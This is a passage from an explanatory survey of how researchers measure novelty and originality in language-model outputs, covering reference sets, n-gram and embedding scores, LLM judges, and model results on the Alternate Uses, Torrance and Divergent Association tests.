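# Measuring novelty and originality in language-model outputs and ideas

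## What novelty is measured against

People use large language models to draft stories, solve practical problems and, increasingly, propose research projects. Whether the results are new matters in all of these uses, and researchers in computer science and psychology have built many scores to measure it. Some scores come from creativity tests that psychologists first wrote for people. Others depend on how much of an output already appears in the model's training text, and others on ratings by experts or another language model.

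A novelty score measures the distance between an output and a reference set, the set of texts, ideas or answers that the researcher has chosen to compare it with. It does not measure the output's quality. Two researchers who use different reference sets can score the same sentence differently without either making a mistake.

### Definitions from psychology and philosophy

Psychologists usually treat novelty as one of two ingredients of creativity. The standard citation, Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger's "The Standard Definition of Creativity" (2012), defines creativity as requiring both originality, meaning novelty, and effectiveness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) lists "useful", "fit" and "appropriate to the task at hand" as other terms psychologists use for the second ingredient. The general term is appropriateness, but studies that grade it on a scale usually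 call it quality.

Philosophers accept that a creative thing must be new, but some deny that it must also be valuable. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims at once. They hold that the device may be creative though it fails even as torture. Studies of language models generally still require both novelty and value. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) measure originality as a response's distance from a reference set and effectiveness as the response's quality. Researchers who agree on the definition still disagree on how to turn it into a score, and Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, describe that step as difficult.

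The definition also doesn't specify to whom an idea must be new. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden separates psychological creativity (P-creativity), where a surprising and valuable idea is new to the person who has it, from historical creativity (H-creativity), where as far as anyone knows nobody has had the idea before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the comparison first, but Boden still counts the girl's remark as truly imaginative. She adds that the girl would deserve less credit if an adult had been steering the conversation that way and had already mentioned some of the key ideas, as a prompt can do for a language model.

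Boden's first category has no single equivalent for a model. "New to the model" could mean absent from its training text or unlike the answers it normally gives. Albalak and colleagues use the second meaning. They argue that historical novelty is nearly impossible to validate outside special cases such as open mathematical conjectures, and that the gap between what is new to a model and what is new to humanity narrows as models absorb more information. The first argument is strong. The second fits their measure less well, because they compare a response with a sample of answers to the same prompt, which is far smaller than everything the model has absorbed. A response could differ greatly from that sample and still repeat a sentence from an old web page.

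Newton's calculus was creative even though Leibniz also invented it. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner attributes this to the fact that Newton did not copy. A score that only compares finished texts can detect a resemblance, but it can't show whether the model copied or produced the same thing independently.

### How a model produces its text

Developers train a language model on a training corpus, a collection of text that can contain trillions of words. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model learns to predict each token from those before it. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user supplies. Developers can then train the base model further on example answers to requests and on judgements about which of two answers is better. This turns it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in ordinary chatbots.

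At each step the model assigns a raw score to every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts these scores into probabilities and randomly draws one token according to them. A higher sampling temperature produces rarer words by making less likely tokens more probable. If token *i* has raw score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). For example, if two candidate tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, the likelier one rises to about 99% at 0.5 and falls to 75% at 2.

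### The reference set

Researchers have compared model outputs with five main kinds of material:

- The training corpus. This comparison bears on whether a model is reproducing what it learned. It needs a corpus that outsiders can search, which is why Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, studied OLMo and Pythia, two model families with open training data.
- Published literature, used mostly for research ideas. Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, define novelty as the degree to which an idea departs from existing knowledge or established patterns. Patent offices make a similar comparison, and Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, recalls a program of the early 1980s whose design for a three-dimensional silicon chip earned a patent.
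- Other people's answers to the same question, as in the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test in which people list unusual uses for a common object.
- Other models' answers. *GENIE* (2026) scores stories against a population of 3,404 stories from 21 models.
- The model's own answers to the same request, from earlier or repeated attempts.

The choice of reference corpus can change a novelty score considerably. Padmakumar and colleagues measured what share of the five-word sequences in a set of existing solutions to practical puzzles, such as how to reach something using only household objects, never appears in a given corpus. For the same solutions, the share was 60% against Dolma, the corpus behind OLMo, and 75% against the Pile, the corpus behind Pythia.

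Changing the reference set may even reverse a conclusion. Padmakumar and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B produced more unseen word sequences than the base version on all three of their tasks. Lu and colleagues had earlier reported that tuning on human feedback lowers a similar score. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the reference set could explain the conflict, since Lu and colleagues searched a large body of internet text and they themselves searched the models' actual training data. They did not test this explanation, and their result covers only one pair of models.

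Comparisons with a model's other answers need particular care because the same formula can measure either diversity or novelty, depending on the comparison set. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) uses a word-matching formula to compare responses to the same prompt with each other, which measures their diversity. It uses the same formula to measure novelty by comparing responses with an outside pool, where a response identical to one in the pool scores zero. One quantity can be high without the other. A model's answers may differ widely from each other while still centring on familiar ideas, or they may all move away from those ideas while remaining similar to each other.

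### The unit of comparison

The simplest unit is the n-gram, a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens. Researchers list every n-gram in an output and look each one up in the reference set. The length of the n-grams matters as much as the reference set. In the puzzle solutions that Padmakumar and colleagues checked against Dolma, 36% of 4-grams were unseen, compared with 60% of 5-grams and 80% of 6-grams. They used only these lengths because shorter n-grams almost always appear in a corpus and longer ones almost never do.

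N-grams register wording, so an old idea in fresh words looks new. To compare meanings instead, researchers use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a text in such a way that similar meanings lie close together. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two such lists point in the same direction:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and the denominator is the product of their vector lengths. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12)/(5 × 5), or 0.96. Semantic distance is one minus this value, or 0.04. Papers use different scales. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, multiply the distance by 100, giving a range of 0 to 200, while Albalak and colleagues cap the distance at 1.

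The unit of comparison and the reference set are separate choices. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) uses the training corpus as its reference set but searches it with embeddings instead of matching runs of words. *CreativeBench* (2026), which tests computer code, adds a semantic distance to a measure of 4-gram difference, so its score depends on both wording and meaning.

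Ideas are harder to define than smaller units of text. To compare stories, *GENIE* uses a language model to write questions about features such as plot, setting and point of view. The system extracts each story's answers, and another model rates how much they differ from the answers for the comparison stories. Each feature gets a separate novelty score, so a story can score high on setting and low on plot.

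### Who or what judges

Researchers can assess novelty with a formula, as with n-grams and embeddings, or ask people to judge it, whether expert or not. They can also use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate or compare outputs. The standard definition of creativity does not discuss the possible role of a subjective judge, as *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity* points out.

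Psychologists expect any score to be reliable, meaning that the same person should score about the same on a retest and two raters should agree on the same text. For *GENIE*, pairs of human annotators judged how similar 3,000 pairs of answers were. Their agreement was 0.59 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is moderate, even though the annotators had a narrow question and written guidelines.

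Validity is the degree to which a score tracks the quality it is meant to measure. A formula is perfectly reliable because it returns the same number every time, but it may still be invalid. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected human ratings of 100 human and 100 AI stories and compared them with automatic scores. The Creativity Index, a formula based on how much of a text matches existing writing, had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with rated creativity, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Their LLM judge gave every AI story full marks for creativity, although the human raters saw no significant difference between the human and AI stories.

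LLM judges do better on some narrower questions. Padmakumar and colleagues used one to grade only the quality of story endings, single lines of poetry and puzzle solutions, and its grades had correlations of 0.53 to 0.62 with human grades. These results do not show how well LLMs judge novelty.

### One answer about a brick

Suppose someone asks a model for an unusual use for a brick, and it replies "grind it into powder and mix a red paint". The comparisons below are invented for illustration.

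| Reference set | Unit | What the comparison turns up | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people's answers | Idea | Walls, doorstops and weapons, but no paint | New |
| 50 further answers from the same model | Idea | Paint or pigment in 31 of them | Stale |
| Training corpus | Run of four words | Four of the reply's six runs never occur | Mostly new |
| Training corpus | Meaning | A craft page on paint from crushed brick, at a semantic distance of 0.1 | Stale |
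| Published books | Idea | A painters' manual with the recipe | Stale |

Even the result in the third row depends on the counting method. If the two runs that do occur are "grind it into powder" and "it into powder and", then four of the six runs, or 67%, are unseen. *One Model, Many Modes* counts words instead of runs, and treats a word as covered if it falls inside any matching run. The first five words of the reply are then covered and the last four are not, so 44% of the words are uncovered.

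A psychologist who wants to know whether the reply would stand out among human answers needs the first row. A user who plans to ask the model for fifty ideas would benefit from the second, and someone worried about copying needs the third and fourth.

### Why nonsense scores well

The reply "brick the of lantern seven marmalade" would have counted as new under every comparison in the table. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ different five-word runs, and a corpus of ten trillion words contains at most 10¹³ of them, or one in ten million. A run of five words drawn at random will therefore almost certainly be absent from the corpus. Embedding comparisons have the same weakness, because words drawn at random tend to be far apart in meaning.

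Nakajima and colleagues showed this on a test where the goal is to name nouns as different from one another as possible. They drew nouns at random from a dictionary database and scored them by average semantic distance. No family of language models beat the random draw at any temperature they tried. Raising the temperature of a single model produces a milder version of the effect. When Padmakumar and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 2 for the base version of OLMo-7B, the share of unseen word sequences kept increasing, but the quality of the text eventually declined.

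A novelty score needs a separate check on whether the output makes sense because, as Kant acknowledged, "there can be original nonsense". The check can be a crude filter. *GENIE* first discards stories below a minimum coherence score, because incoherent ones would otherwise receive artificially high novelty scores.

A filter of this sort removes gibberish, but not text that is unseen but dull, or text that reads well alone but fails in its context. For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) gathered 8,618 annotations from expert writers, who judged whether expressions in human and AI text were novel, made sense and worked in context. More novel wording tended to be judged more creative, but about 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty were not judged creative. Many of these may have made sense, since a plain sentence with an unusual name in it can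 also contain word sequences that appear in no corpus.

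## Alternate-uses and Torrance tests given to models

Creativity tests from psychology compare an answer with what people usually say to the same question, rather than counting unseen word sequences, and a human rater can often give nonsense a low score. Researchers have repeatedly given language models two of these tests, the Alternate Uses Task (AUT) and the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking.

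### How the tests work

In the alternate uses task (AUT), people list unusual uses for a common object, usually within a few minutes. The task goes back to the psychologist J. P. Guilford and tests divergent thinking, which means producing many different answers to an open question. The Torrance tests contain both verbal and visual tasks. In one verbal task, people give the consequences of an impossible event, such as humans no longer needing sleep.

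Both tests can produce four scores:

- Fluency is the number of valid answers.
- Flexibility is the number of different categories the answers fall into.
- Originality is how unusual the answers are.
- Elaboration is the amount of detail, which some researchers measure by counting words.

Originality is the hardest of these to score. One method awards an answer points if few other test-takers gave it, so their answers serve as the reference set. Scorers must remove nonsense answers before counting.

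Many studies of models use human ratings instead. In *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, Koivisto and Grassini (2023) asked six briefly trained raters to grade every answer from 1 to 5, valuing novelty above usefulness. They asked the raters to give common uses a low score and confusing or illogical ones a 1. A low rating can therefore mean that an answer is familiar or that it makes no sense, so the score combines novelty with a minimum of appropriateness.

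Software can replace the raters. Some programs measure the semantic distance between the object's name and the answer. Others are language models trained on human ratings. The best known of these is Ocsai, whose scores have a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings, according to *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026). That is a close match, but it leaves about a third of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

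### Two lists of uses for a tin can

*Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test* (Stevenson, Smal and colleagues, 2022) prints two lists of uses for a tin can, one from a student and one from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. GPT-3 gave six uses: a herb garden, a wind chime, candle holders, a miniature Zen garden, a robot and a night light. The student gave ten: a mirror, toys, jewellery, wallpaper, something to throw, a knife, a key ring, a rattle, art and a reminder of Andy Warhol.

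GPT-3 gave 6 answers and the student gave 10, so their fluency scores are 6 and 10. For flexibility, a judge might sort GPT-3's answers into four categories (gardens, lights, wind chimes and toys) and the student's into six (mirrors, toys, decoration, weapons, key rings and art). The student scores higher if flexibility is the number of categories. Stevenson and colleagues instead divide that number by the number of answers, which penalises longer lists and puts GPT-3 ahead, with 4/6 (0.67) against the student's 6/10 (0.60).

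The same can happen with originality. Suppose 100 other people do the task, and an answer earns a point if no more than five of them give it. If GPT-3 earns points for the robot and the Zen garden, and the student earns points for the mirror, the wallpaper and Andy Warhol, then the student leads by 3 to 2 on total points, but GPT-3 leads by 0.33 to 0.30 on points per answer. A researcher who compares only the best answers might prefer the student again, since few people would think of Warhol.

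### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Stevenson and colleagues compared 42 psychology students in Amsterdam with 144 runs of GPT-3 on alternate uses for a book, a fork and a tin can. Two judges rated the answers without knowing which came from the model. The students scored higher on originality and surprise, while GPT-3 scored higher on usefulness. The gap was wider for usefulness (a regression coefficient of 0.55) than for originality (0.17). In both groups, more original answers tended to be less useful, with correlations of −0.56 for the students and −0.61 for GPT-3. GPT-3 may have scored lower on originality partly because it gave more practical answers.

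The comparison was uneven. The researchers had tried different instructions and settings to get the best from GPT-3, whereas the students received a single short instruction. The students also wrote in Dutch, and some of their wit may have been lost in translation.

The next generation of models did better. In spring 2023, Koivisto and Grassini tested ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT with GPT-4, and Copy.ai, a writing tool based on GPT-3, against 256 paid online participants. Each chatbot completed 11 sessions with four objects: a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. Human raters gave the chatbots' answers an average of 2.91 out of 5 and the people's answers 2.47. For the best answer to each object, the averages were 3.61 for the chatbots and 3.18 for the people. After adjustment for the number of answers, the gap was 0.45 for all answers and 0.40 for the best ones. The 0.40 figure comes from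 Koivisto and Grassini (2024), *Author Correction*, which fixed an error in the code for the best-answer analysis.

Weak human answers account for part of the gap. In 7% of trials, a person's best answer was rated below 2, while no chatbot's best answer was. The chatbots still led when the researchers left out the lowest-performing people. People held the highest score for most objects, which is the result the paper's title refers to. That result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 256 people had far more chances to produce an exceptional answer than 33 chatbot sessions did.

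The participants also had only 30 seconds per object. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* repeated the experiment, first as it was and then with different instructions and a different time limit, because its authors thought the original conditions had put people at a disadvantage. The chatbots had the higher average in both versions, but their lead on best answers was significant only in the original version.

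Guzik, Byrge and Gilde (2023) reported in *The originality of machines* that GPT-4 scored in the top 1% for fluency and originality on the Torrance tests, and at the 97th percentile for flexibility. They sent its answers and those of a group of students to Scholastic Testing Service, the company that scores the tests. The company did not know that AI was involved, according to the University of Montana's *UM Research* (2023). Some of the students also reached the top 1%. The fluency result is the least informative, since a chatbot can produce a long list in seconds.

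*The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* (Hubert, Awa and Zabelina, 2024) controlled for the number of answers by pairing each of 151 people with one GPT-4 session and asking GPT-4 for exactly as many answers as that person had given. GPT-4 still scored higher on originality, with 0.84 against 0.79 for uses of a fork and 0.79 against 0.68 for uses of a rope. It also scored higher on two questions about the consequences of impossible events. These scores measure the semantic distance between the prompt and the answer, and no human judged whether GPT-4's answers were more original.

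### Whether scores have stopped rising

In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) gave the AUT to 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3. They scored the answers with Ocsai and ranked them against those of the 151 people in Hubert and colleagues' study. Every model beat the average person. When the prompt asked for unconventional uses, the models' average percentile ranks ranged from 66 for Gemini Pro to 78 for GPT-4o.

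Only 3 of 1,061 model responses (0.28%) reached the top tenth of the human range. Haase and colleagues calculate from this that people are about 36 times more likely to produce a standout idea, but this probably overstates the difference. The paper counts 56 or 112 responses for each model under this prompt, even though every request was for 100 uses, so a "response" seems to be a whole list rather than a single use. An average over dozens of uses will rarely be extreme, while the people in the comparison gave only about seven uses per object. A model could therefore have produced many uses that would score in the top tenth without any of its lists scoring that high.

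Long lists of answers may also lower the mean rating directly. In Koivisto and Grassini's data, each additional answer reduced the mean rating by about 0.09 and raised the best answer's rating by about 0.14.

The evidence for a plateau on the AUT is thin because it comes from only five objects. GPT-4 averaged 3.22 on them in March 2023, and the 2025 figure was 3.67. Haase and colleagues report no significant difference, but the p-value was 0.059, just over the usual 0.05 threshold. If nothing had really changed, a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time. A comparison of so few objects could easily miss a real improvement. Haase and colleagues' evidence of a decline comes from the Divergent Association Task (DAT), which asks for ten nouns as different from each other as possible.

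### GPT-4o against two halves of a class

Domanti and colleagues took AUT answers from 81 psychology students, who had three minutes each to name uses for a shoe and a fork, and gave the same instructions to GPT-4o in 81 separate chats. Two expert coders rated all the answers for originality without knowing their source, and they agreed closely. Because an average doesn't show how much people vary, the researchers split the students at the median of their own originality scores into "higher creative" and "lower creative" halves.

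Across all answers, GPT-4o scored 0.03 points higher on originality than the lower half of contestants (95% confidence interval 0.0003 to 0.052) and 0.12 points lower than the upper half. On each contestant's three most original answers, it scored 0.24 points higher than the lower half and 0.34 points lower than the upper half.

This result is less striking because the researchers sorted the students by the same score that they then compared. The upper half was bound to beat the lower half, and any model that scored near the middle of the class was likely to fall between the two. GPT-4o's lead over the lower half also depends on a few students with very low scores, who pulled down their group's mean. GPT-4o had the higher mean, at 1.99 against 1.97, but the median student in the lower half scored 2.00 and the median GPT-4o chat 1.98.

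The top-three comparison also favors GPT-4o because more answers give more chances of a good one. GPT-4o gave 43.8 answers per chat on average, while students in the lower half gave 12.2 and those in the upper half 19.1. This weakens GPT-4o's win over the lower half and makes the upper half's win over GPT-4o more impressive.

Both teams collected their AUT answers in the first week of March 2025, so even the 2026 paper describes a model that OpenAI has since replaced. Neither result shows how current models would score.

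### Why the studies disagree

Domanti and colleagues also compiled a table of eight earlier comparisons between people and models on divergent-thinking tests. People scored higher in some and models in others. *Artificial muses* (Haase and Hanel, 2023) found no overall difference between 100 people and six chatbots, although 9.4% of the people beat the best chatbot. Domanti and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences in procedure, in the participants' motivation and ability, and in the models, which improved over the period. The following table lists the AUT experiments described above.

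| Study | Contestants | Number of answers | Who or what scored originality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and colleagues | 42 students, GPT-3 | Students unlimited, GPT-3 asked for 9 or 10 | Two judges | Students ahead |
| Koivisto and Grassini | 256 people, three chatbots | Chatbots asked for 1 to 6, to resemble people | Six raters, semantic distance | Chatbots ahead on average |
| Hubert and colleagues | 151 people, GPT-4 | Matched one to one | Semantic distance | GPT-4 ahead |
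| Haase and colleagues | 151 people, 14 models | Models asked for 100 | Ocsai | All models above the average person |
| Domanti and colleagues | 81 students, GPT-4o | Unmatched | Two experts | GPT-4o between the two halves |

Different scorers can rank the same answers differently. Koivisto and Grassini's human raters placed GPT-4 above the other two chatbots, but semantic distance showed no difference among the three. For a box, the raters preferred GPT-4's "cat amusement park" to the "cat playhouse" suggested by GPT-3.5 and one person. The researchers suspect that people notice surprise or humour that semantic distance doesn't measure. The choice of scorer also matters when reading Domanti and colleagues' table, which lists Ocsai as the scorer in Hubert and colleagues' study, although that study used a semantic-distance tool from the same platform.

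Chatbots write longer answers than people do, and length can distort an automatic score. Koivisto and Grassini limited the chatbots to three words per answer because most people wrote one to three words. They also deleted "DIY" from phrases such as "DIY cat bed" because the word raised semantic distance without changing the idea, and the chatbots used it far more often than people did. Hubert and colleagues matched the number of answers but did not limit answer length.

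Instructions also change the scores. When Haase and colleagues asked for unconventional uses instead of practical, feasible ones, GPT-4o's average percentile rank rose from 61 to 78. The instructions in published studies differ at least as much. Hubert and colleagues told both people and GPT-4 that ideas "don't have to be practical or realistic". *CreativityPrism* (2025), a framework for evaluating models, includes an AUT prompt that treats unfeasible uses as less creative and forbids answers that contradict the laws of physics. It also includes follow-up messages that press the model to improve, beginning with "Really? Is this the best you can do?", whereas people tested in a psychology laboratory normally get no second chance.

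These differences may explain why Tang and Kejriwal's (2024) review, *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, reached a less favourable conclusion than most of the experiments in the table. It concluded that models do well at storytelling but struggle with divergent-thinking tasks that require real-world context. An AUT instruction that allows impractical uses removes much of that requirement.

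### Test items in the training data

A model's training data may include the test it is given. Stevenson and colleagues gave GPT-3 other creativity problems, including the Remote Associates Test, in which people look for a word that links several others. Some of its replies seemed to come word for word from journal articles or test manuals, so the researchers concluded that many creativity tests were probably in its training data.

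AUT answers are especially likely to appear in training data because researchers reuse a small set of objects. Stevenson et al., Hubert et al. and Domanti et al. all used a fork, and two of the five studies in the table used a rope. Stevenson et al. also put their participants' answers online, where developers could collect them to train later models. Haase et al. found that the 14 models' scores varied less on the AUT than on the DAT, and they suggest that training data may contain so many AUT answers that all the models do well on it. This explanation fits their results, but they did not test it. Domanti et al. cite Haase and Hanel's reply that a model does not necessarily repeat an answer just because its training data contains it.

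Determining whether a model invented a use or recalled it would require searching its training corpus, which OpenAI does not publish for the GPT models used in most of this research. Koivisto and Grassini propose new tests for which no earlier ideas exist. They point out that people, too, may recall a use they have come across instead of inventing one.

Small item sets can make results less reliable even without leakage. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* warns that a test with only a few everyday objects may fail to distinguish creativity from familiarity. *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds that chance has more influence on results when the list of fixed questions is short. In Koivisto and Grassini's experiment, GPT-4's advantage in average ratings did not extend to the pencil, so a study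 that used only pencils might have found no advantage.

### What a high score predicts

Psychologists use these tests because they hope the scores reflect creativity outside the test, but in people the connection is weak. Haase and colleagues cite a 2015 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, which found an average correlation of 0.27 between divergent thinking and other measures related to creativity. This was the strongest link among the individual traits it examined, but it accounts for only about 7% of the variation between people. Haase and colleagues therefore treat the AUT as a sign of creative potential.

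There is little reason to assume that even this modest link holds for models. The correlation describes differences between people, who share a similar kind of memory and get tired or bored in similar ways. Domanti and colleagues found a sign that models' scores may arise differently. They asked the students and GPT-4o to list animals, foods and word associations, then built networks from the words that tended to occur together. People with more flexible networks usually have more original ideas, and the upper half of the class did have a more flexible network than the lower half. GPT-4o's network was more rigid than either half's, yet GPT-4o scored higher on originality than the lower half.

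*Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) directly checked models' test scores against how well they did creative work in marketing. It gave 16 models tasks adapted from the Torrance tests and the DAT, and had 678 advertising and marketing professionals judge 11,012 pairs of the models' ideas for real brands. The test scores only partly matched the professionals' preferences. However, the professionals barely distinguished the models, and would have preferred the top-ranked one to the bottom-ranked one only about 61% of the time. With differences that small, even a valid test would have had trouble ranking the models correctly.

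## Scores based on distance between word meanings

Scoring the Alternate Uses Task requires human raters or a program trained to imitate them. In 2021 the psychologist Jay Olson and colleagues published the Divergent Association Task (DAT), a faster test that needs neither. A person or a model names ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, and a formula turns the semantic distances between the nouns into a score. Researchers now often give the DAT to language models and have built several other scores on the same principle.

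### How the DAT works

Test-takers may use only single English nouns, with no names and no technical terms. The scoring program usually keeps the first seven valid words, so a misspelling or two does no harm. Seven words make 21 pairs, and the score is 100 times the average semantic distance over all pairs. For *n* words:

DAT = 100 × 2/(*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(**w**ᵢ, **w**ⱼ)), summed over every pair *i* < *j*

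Suppose a list had only three words, whose pairs had cosine similarities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. The distances would be 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, which average 0.80, so the list would score 80.

Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026) report in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* that people typically score between 50 and 100. Hubert and colleagues' participants averaged 76.95 and took about two minutes. One pair of closely related words lowers the score only slightly. If "cat" and "dog" were at a distance of 0.2, instead of 0.8 for an unrelated pair, a seven-word list would lose 100 × 0.6/21, or about 3 points.

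The embeddings normally come from GloVe, which gives each word a single list of 300 numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Two nouns are far apart if they tend to appear near different words.

The DAT compares the words in an answer only with each other, not with an outside reference set, so strictly speaking it measures variety within one answer rather than novelty. Someone who memorised seven unrelated nouns could repeat them at every sitting and get the same high score.

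### Chains, objects and stories

Forward flow, which the psychologist Kurt Gray and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies semantic distance to free association. People start from a given word and write down what comes to mind, one word after another. The score measures how far each new word is in meaning from all the words before it.

Qiu and Hu (2025), in *Deep Associations, High Creativity*, adapted the method for models and called it Parallel Association Chain Evaluation (PACE). The model receives a seed word and names three words associated with it. Each of these begins a separate chain of 20 words, including the seed, in which every new word should relate only to the one immediately before it. For a chain of *L* words, the score is:

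PACE = 1/(*L* − 1) × Σᵢ [ 1/(*i* − 1) × Σⱼ (1 − cos(**w**ᵢ, **w**ⱼ)) ], with *i* from 2 to *L* and *j* from 1 to *i* − 1

The chain "rock, stone, beach" can illustrate the scoring, with invented distances of 0.3 between rock and stone, 0.7 between rock and beach, and 0.6 between stone and beach. "Stone" contributes 0.3, its distance from "rock". "Beach" contributes 0.65, the average of its distances from the two earlier words. The chain's score is the average of these contributions, 0.475. A model's overall score is the average across all its chains. Qiu and Hu used 110 seeds.

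*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) includes an example chain that goes from "rock" through "hourglass", "smoke" and "tobacco" to "shirt". Each step is ordinary, but the last word is far in meaning from the first. The PACE prompt never mentions distance, so a model has less reason to choose distant words than it does on the DAT. The model is also told to explain each link briefly, but the formula doesn't use the explanations, so a chain of unrelated words would still score well.

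Qiu and Hu compared models with people from Gray's study. The best models did about as well as a representative sample of American adults, while professional actors scored higher than both. The models' scores varied less, ranging from 0.69 to 0.83, compared with 0.35 to 0.85 for people.

For the Alternate Uses Task, the score is a single distance, 1 − cos(**object**, **answer**). If the object is a brick, "doorstop" should score lower than "paint" because it is closer in meaning to "brick". If an answer has several words, the program must first combine their embeddings, for example by averaging them. The score measures only distance from the object, so an irrelevant answer can score higher than a clever use.

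Researchers can score whole stories with divergent semantic integration (DSI), which averages the distances between the words of a text. It uses embeddings that depend on the surrounding sentence, so "bank" gets different numbers in a sentence about a river than in one about money. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that haikus and film synopses by people scored higher on DSI than those by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The people's haikus also strayed further from nature, the form's traditional subject, which may explain part of their lead, because straying from the expected subject can raise the score.

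### People and models on the DAT

Bellemare-Pepin, Olson and colleagues made the largest comparison, using answers from 100,000 people in five English-speaking countries, balanced by age and sex, and 500 answers from each model. GPT-4 scored above the human average, Google's GeminiPro scored about average, and the other models in the main comparison scored below average. In a wider set of models released up to June 2025, several scored above the human average, but none scored above the average of the top half of people.

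The human sample is large but self-selected, since people came to the test's website after reading or hearing about it. As in Domanti and colleagues' experiment, the top half of people is a demanding standard because it is selected using the same score on which people and models are compared. Some people in the top half probably had a lucky list and would score lower on a second attempt, whereas luck has almost no effect on a model's average over 500 lists.

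GPT-4 was already close to this standard. At a temperature of 1.5, it averaged 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half lies at about the 79th percentile. Newer models have probably passed the standard. Schapiro and colleagues, who also scored the DAT with GloVe, report averages of 91.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 91.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is indirect because the two teams used different prompts and temperatures.

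These results also weaken the evidence that models have become worse at the test. Haase and colleagues gave the DAT to their 14 models in February 2025 and found that GPT-4o averaged 77.3, below the 84.6 that Hubert and colleagues had reported for GPT-4 in 2023. Schapiro and colleagues later measured GPT-4o at 84.5, almost the same as GPT-4's earlier score. The apparent decline may therefore come from differences in the prompt, temperature or model version.

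Haase and colleagues' other results show how misleading a single trial can be. The models they tested scored at the 60th percentile of human scores on average, with individual models' averages ranging from the 23rd for a small DeepSeek model to the 82nd for Llama 3.3. Individual answers ranged from below the 1st percentile to above the 99th, and only Llama 3.3 scored above the human average in all 100 attempts.

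*Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* collected 700 answers from each of 35 models, which ranged from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Gains in divergent creativity shrank as the models grew.

### Adding a cue word

Nakajima and colleagues proposed the conditional DAT after random nouns scored higher than every model in their DAT experiment. In the conditional version, the model receives a cue word and names ten nouns that differ from each other but all relate to the cue. For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's answer included "harmony", "coalition" and "fragmentation".

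Nakajima and colleagues score each list for novelty, which is its ordinary DAT score, and for appropriateness, which is 100 times the average of 1 + cos(**cue**, **word**) and rises as the words come closer to the cue. They compared each model's appropriateness with that of random nouns. A model passed if its average was significantly higher (*p* < 0.001 after correction for multiple comparisons), and its final score was then its novelty alone.

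All 15 models passed. Smaller, faster models such as GPT-4o mini generally had the highest final scores, while larger ones kept closer to the cue and varied their words less. Nakajima and colleagues hypothesize that scale, instruction tuning and safety training make models more appropriate and less creative.

Part of the trade-off is geometric, since words that all lie near the same point also lie near each other. If seven words have an average cosine similarity of *a* to the cue, their average similarity to each other is at least (7*a*² − 1)/6. The highest possible novelty score is therefore 98 when *a* is 0.4, 75 when it is 0.6, and 42 when it is 0.8.

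The scoring rule favours models that stay far from the cue. A model's answers have to be more relevant to the cue than random nouns, which is easy to achieve. The researchers calculated that about 11 answers would have been enough to show the difference even for the model nearest to random, and each model gave more than 500. Once a model passes this test, extra relevance doesn't raise its score and usually lowers its novelty. The test also applies to a model's average, so an irrelevant word in a particular list still adds to the score. The smaller models' lead may reflect this rule as much as any creative ability.

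The study provides little evidence of how people would do. Its human data consist of 99 lists from 11 people the researchers knew, nine of them native Dutch speakers, and the researchers treat the comparison as exploratory.

### High scores without creativity

A short program can beat both people and models on the original DAT. Schapiro and colleagues gave it about 42,000 nouns and their embeddings. It picks the first noun at random, then fills the list by repeatedly adding the noun with the lowest average cosine similarity to those already chosen. This method is called greedy because it takes the best option at each step without planning ahead.

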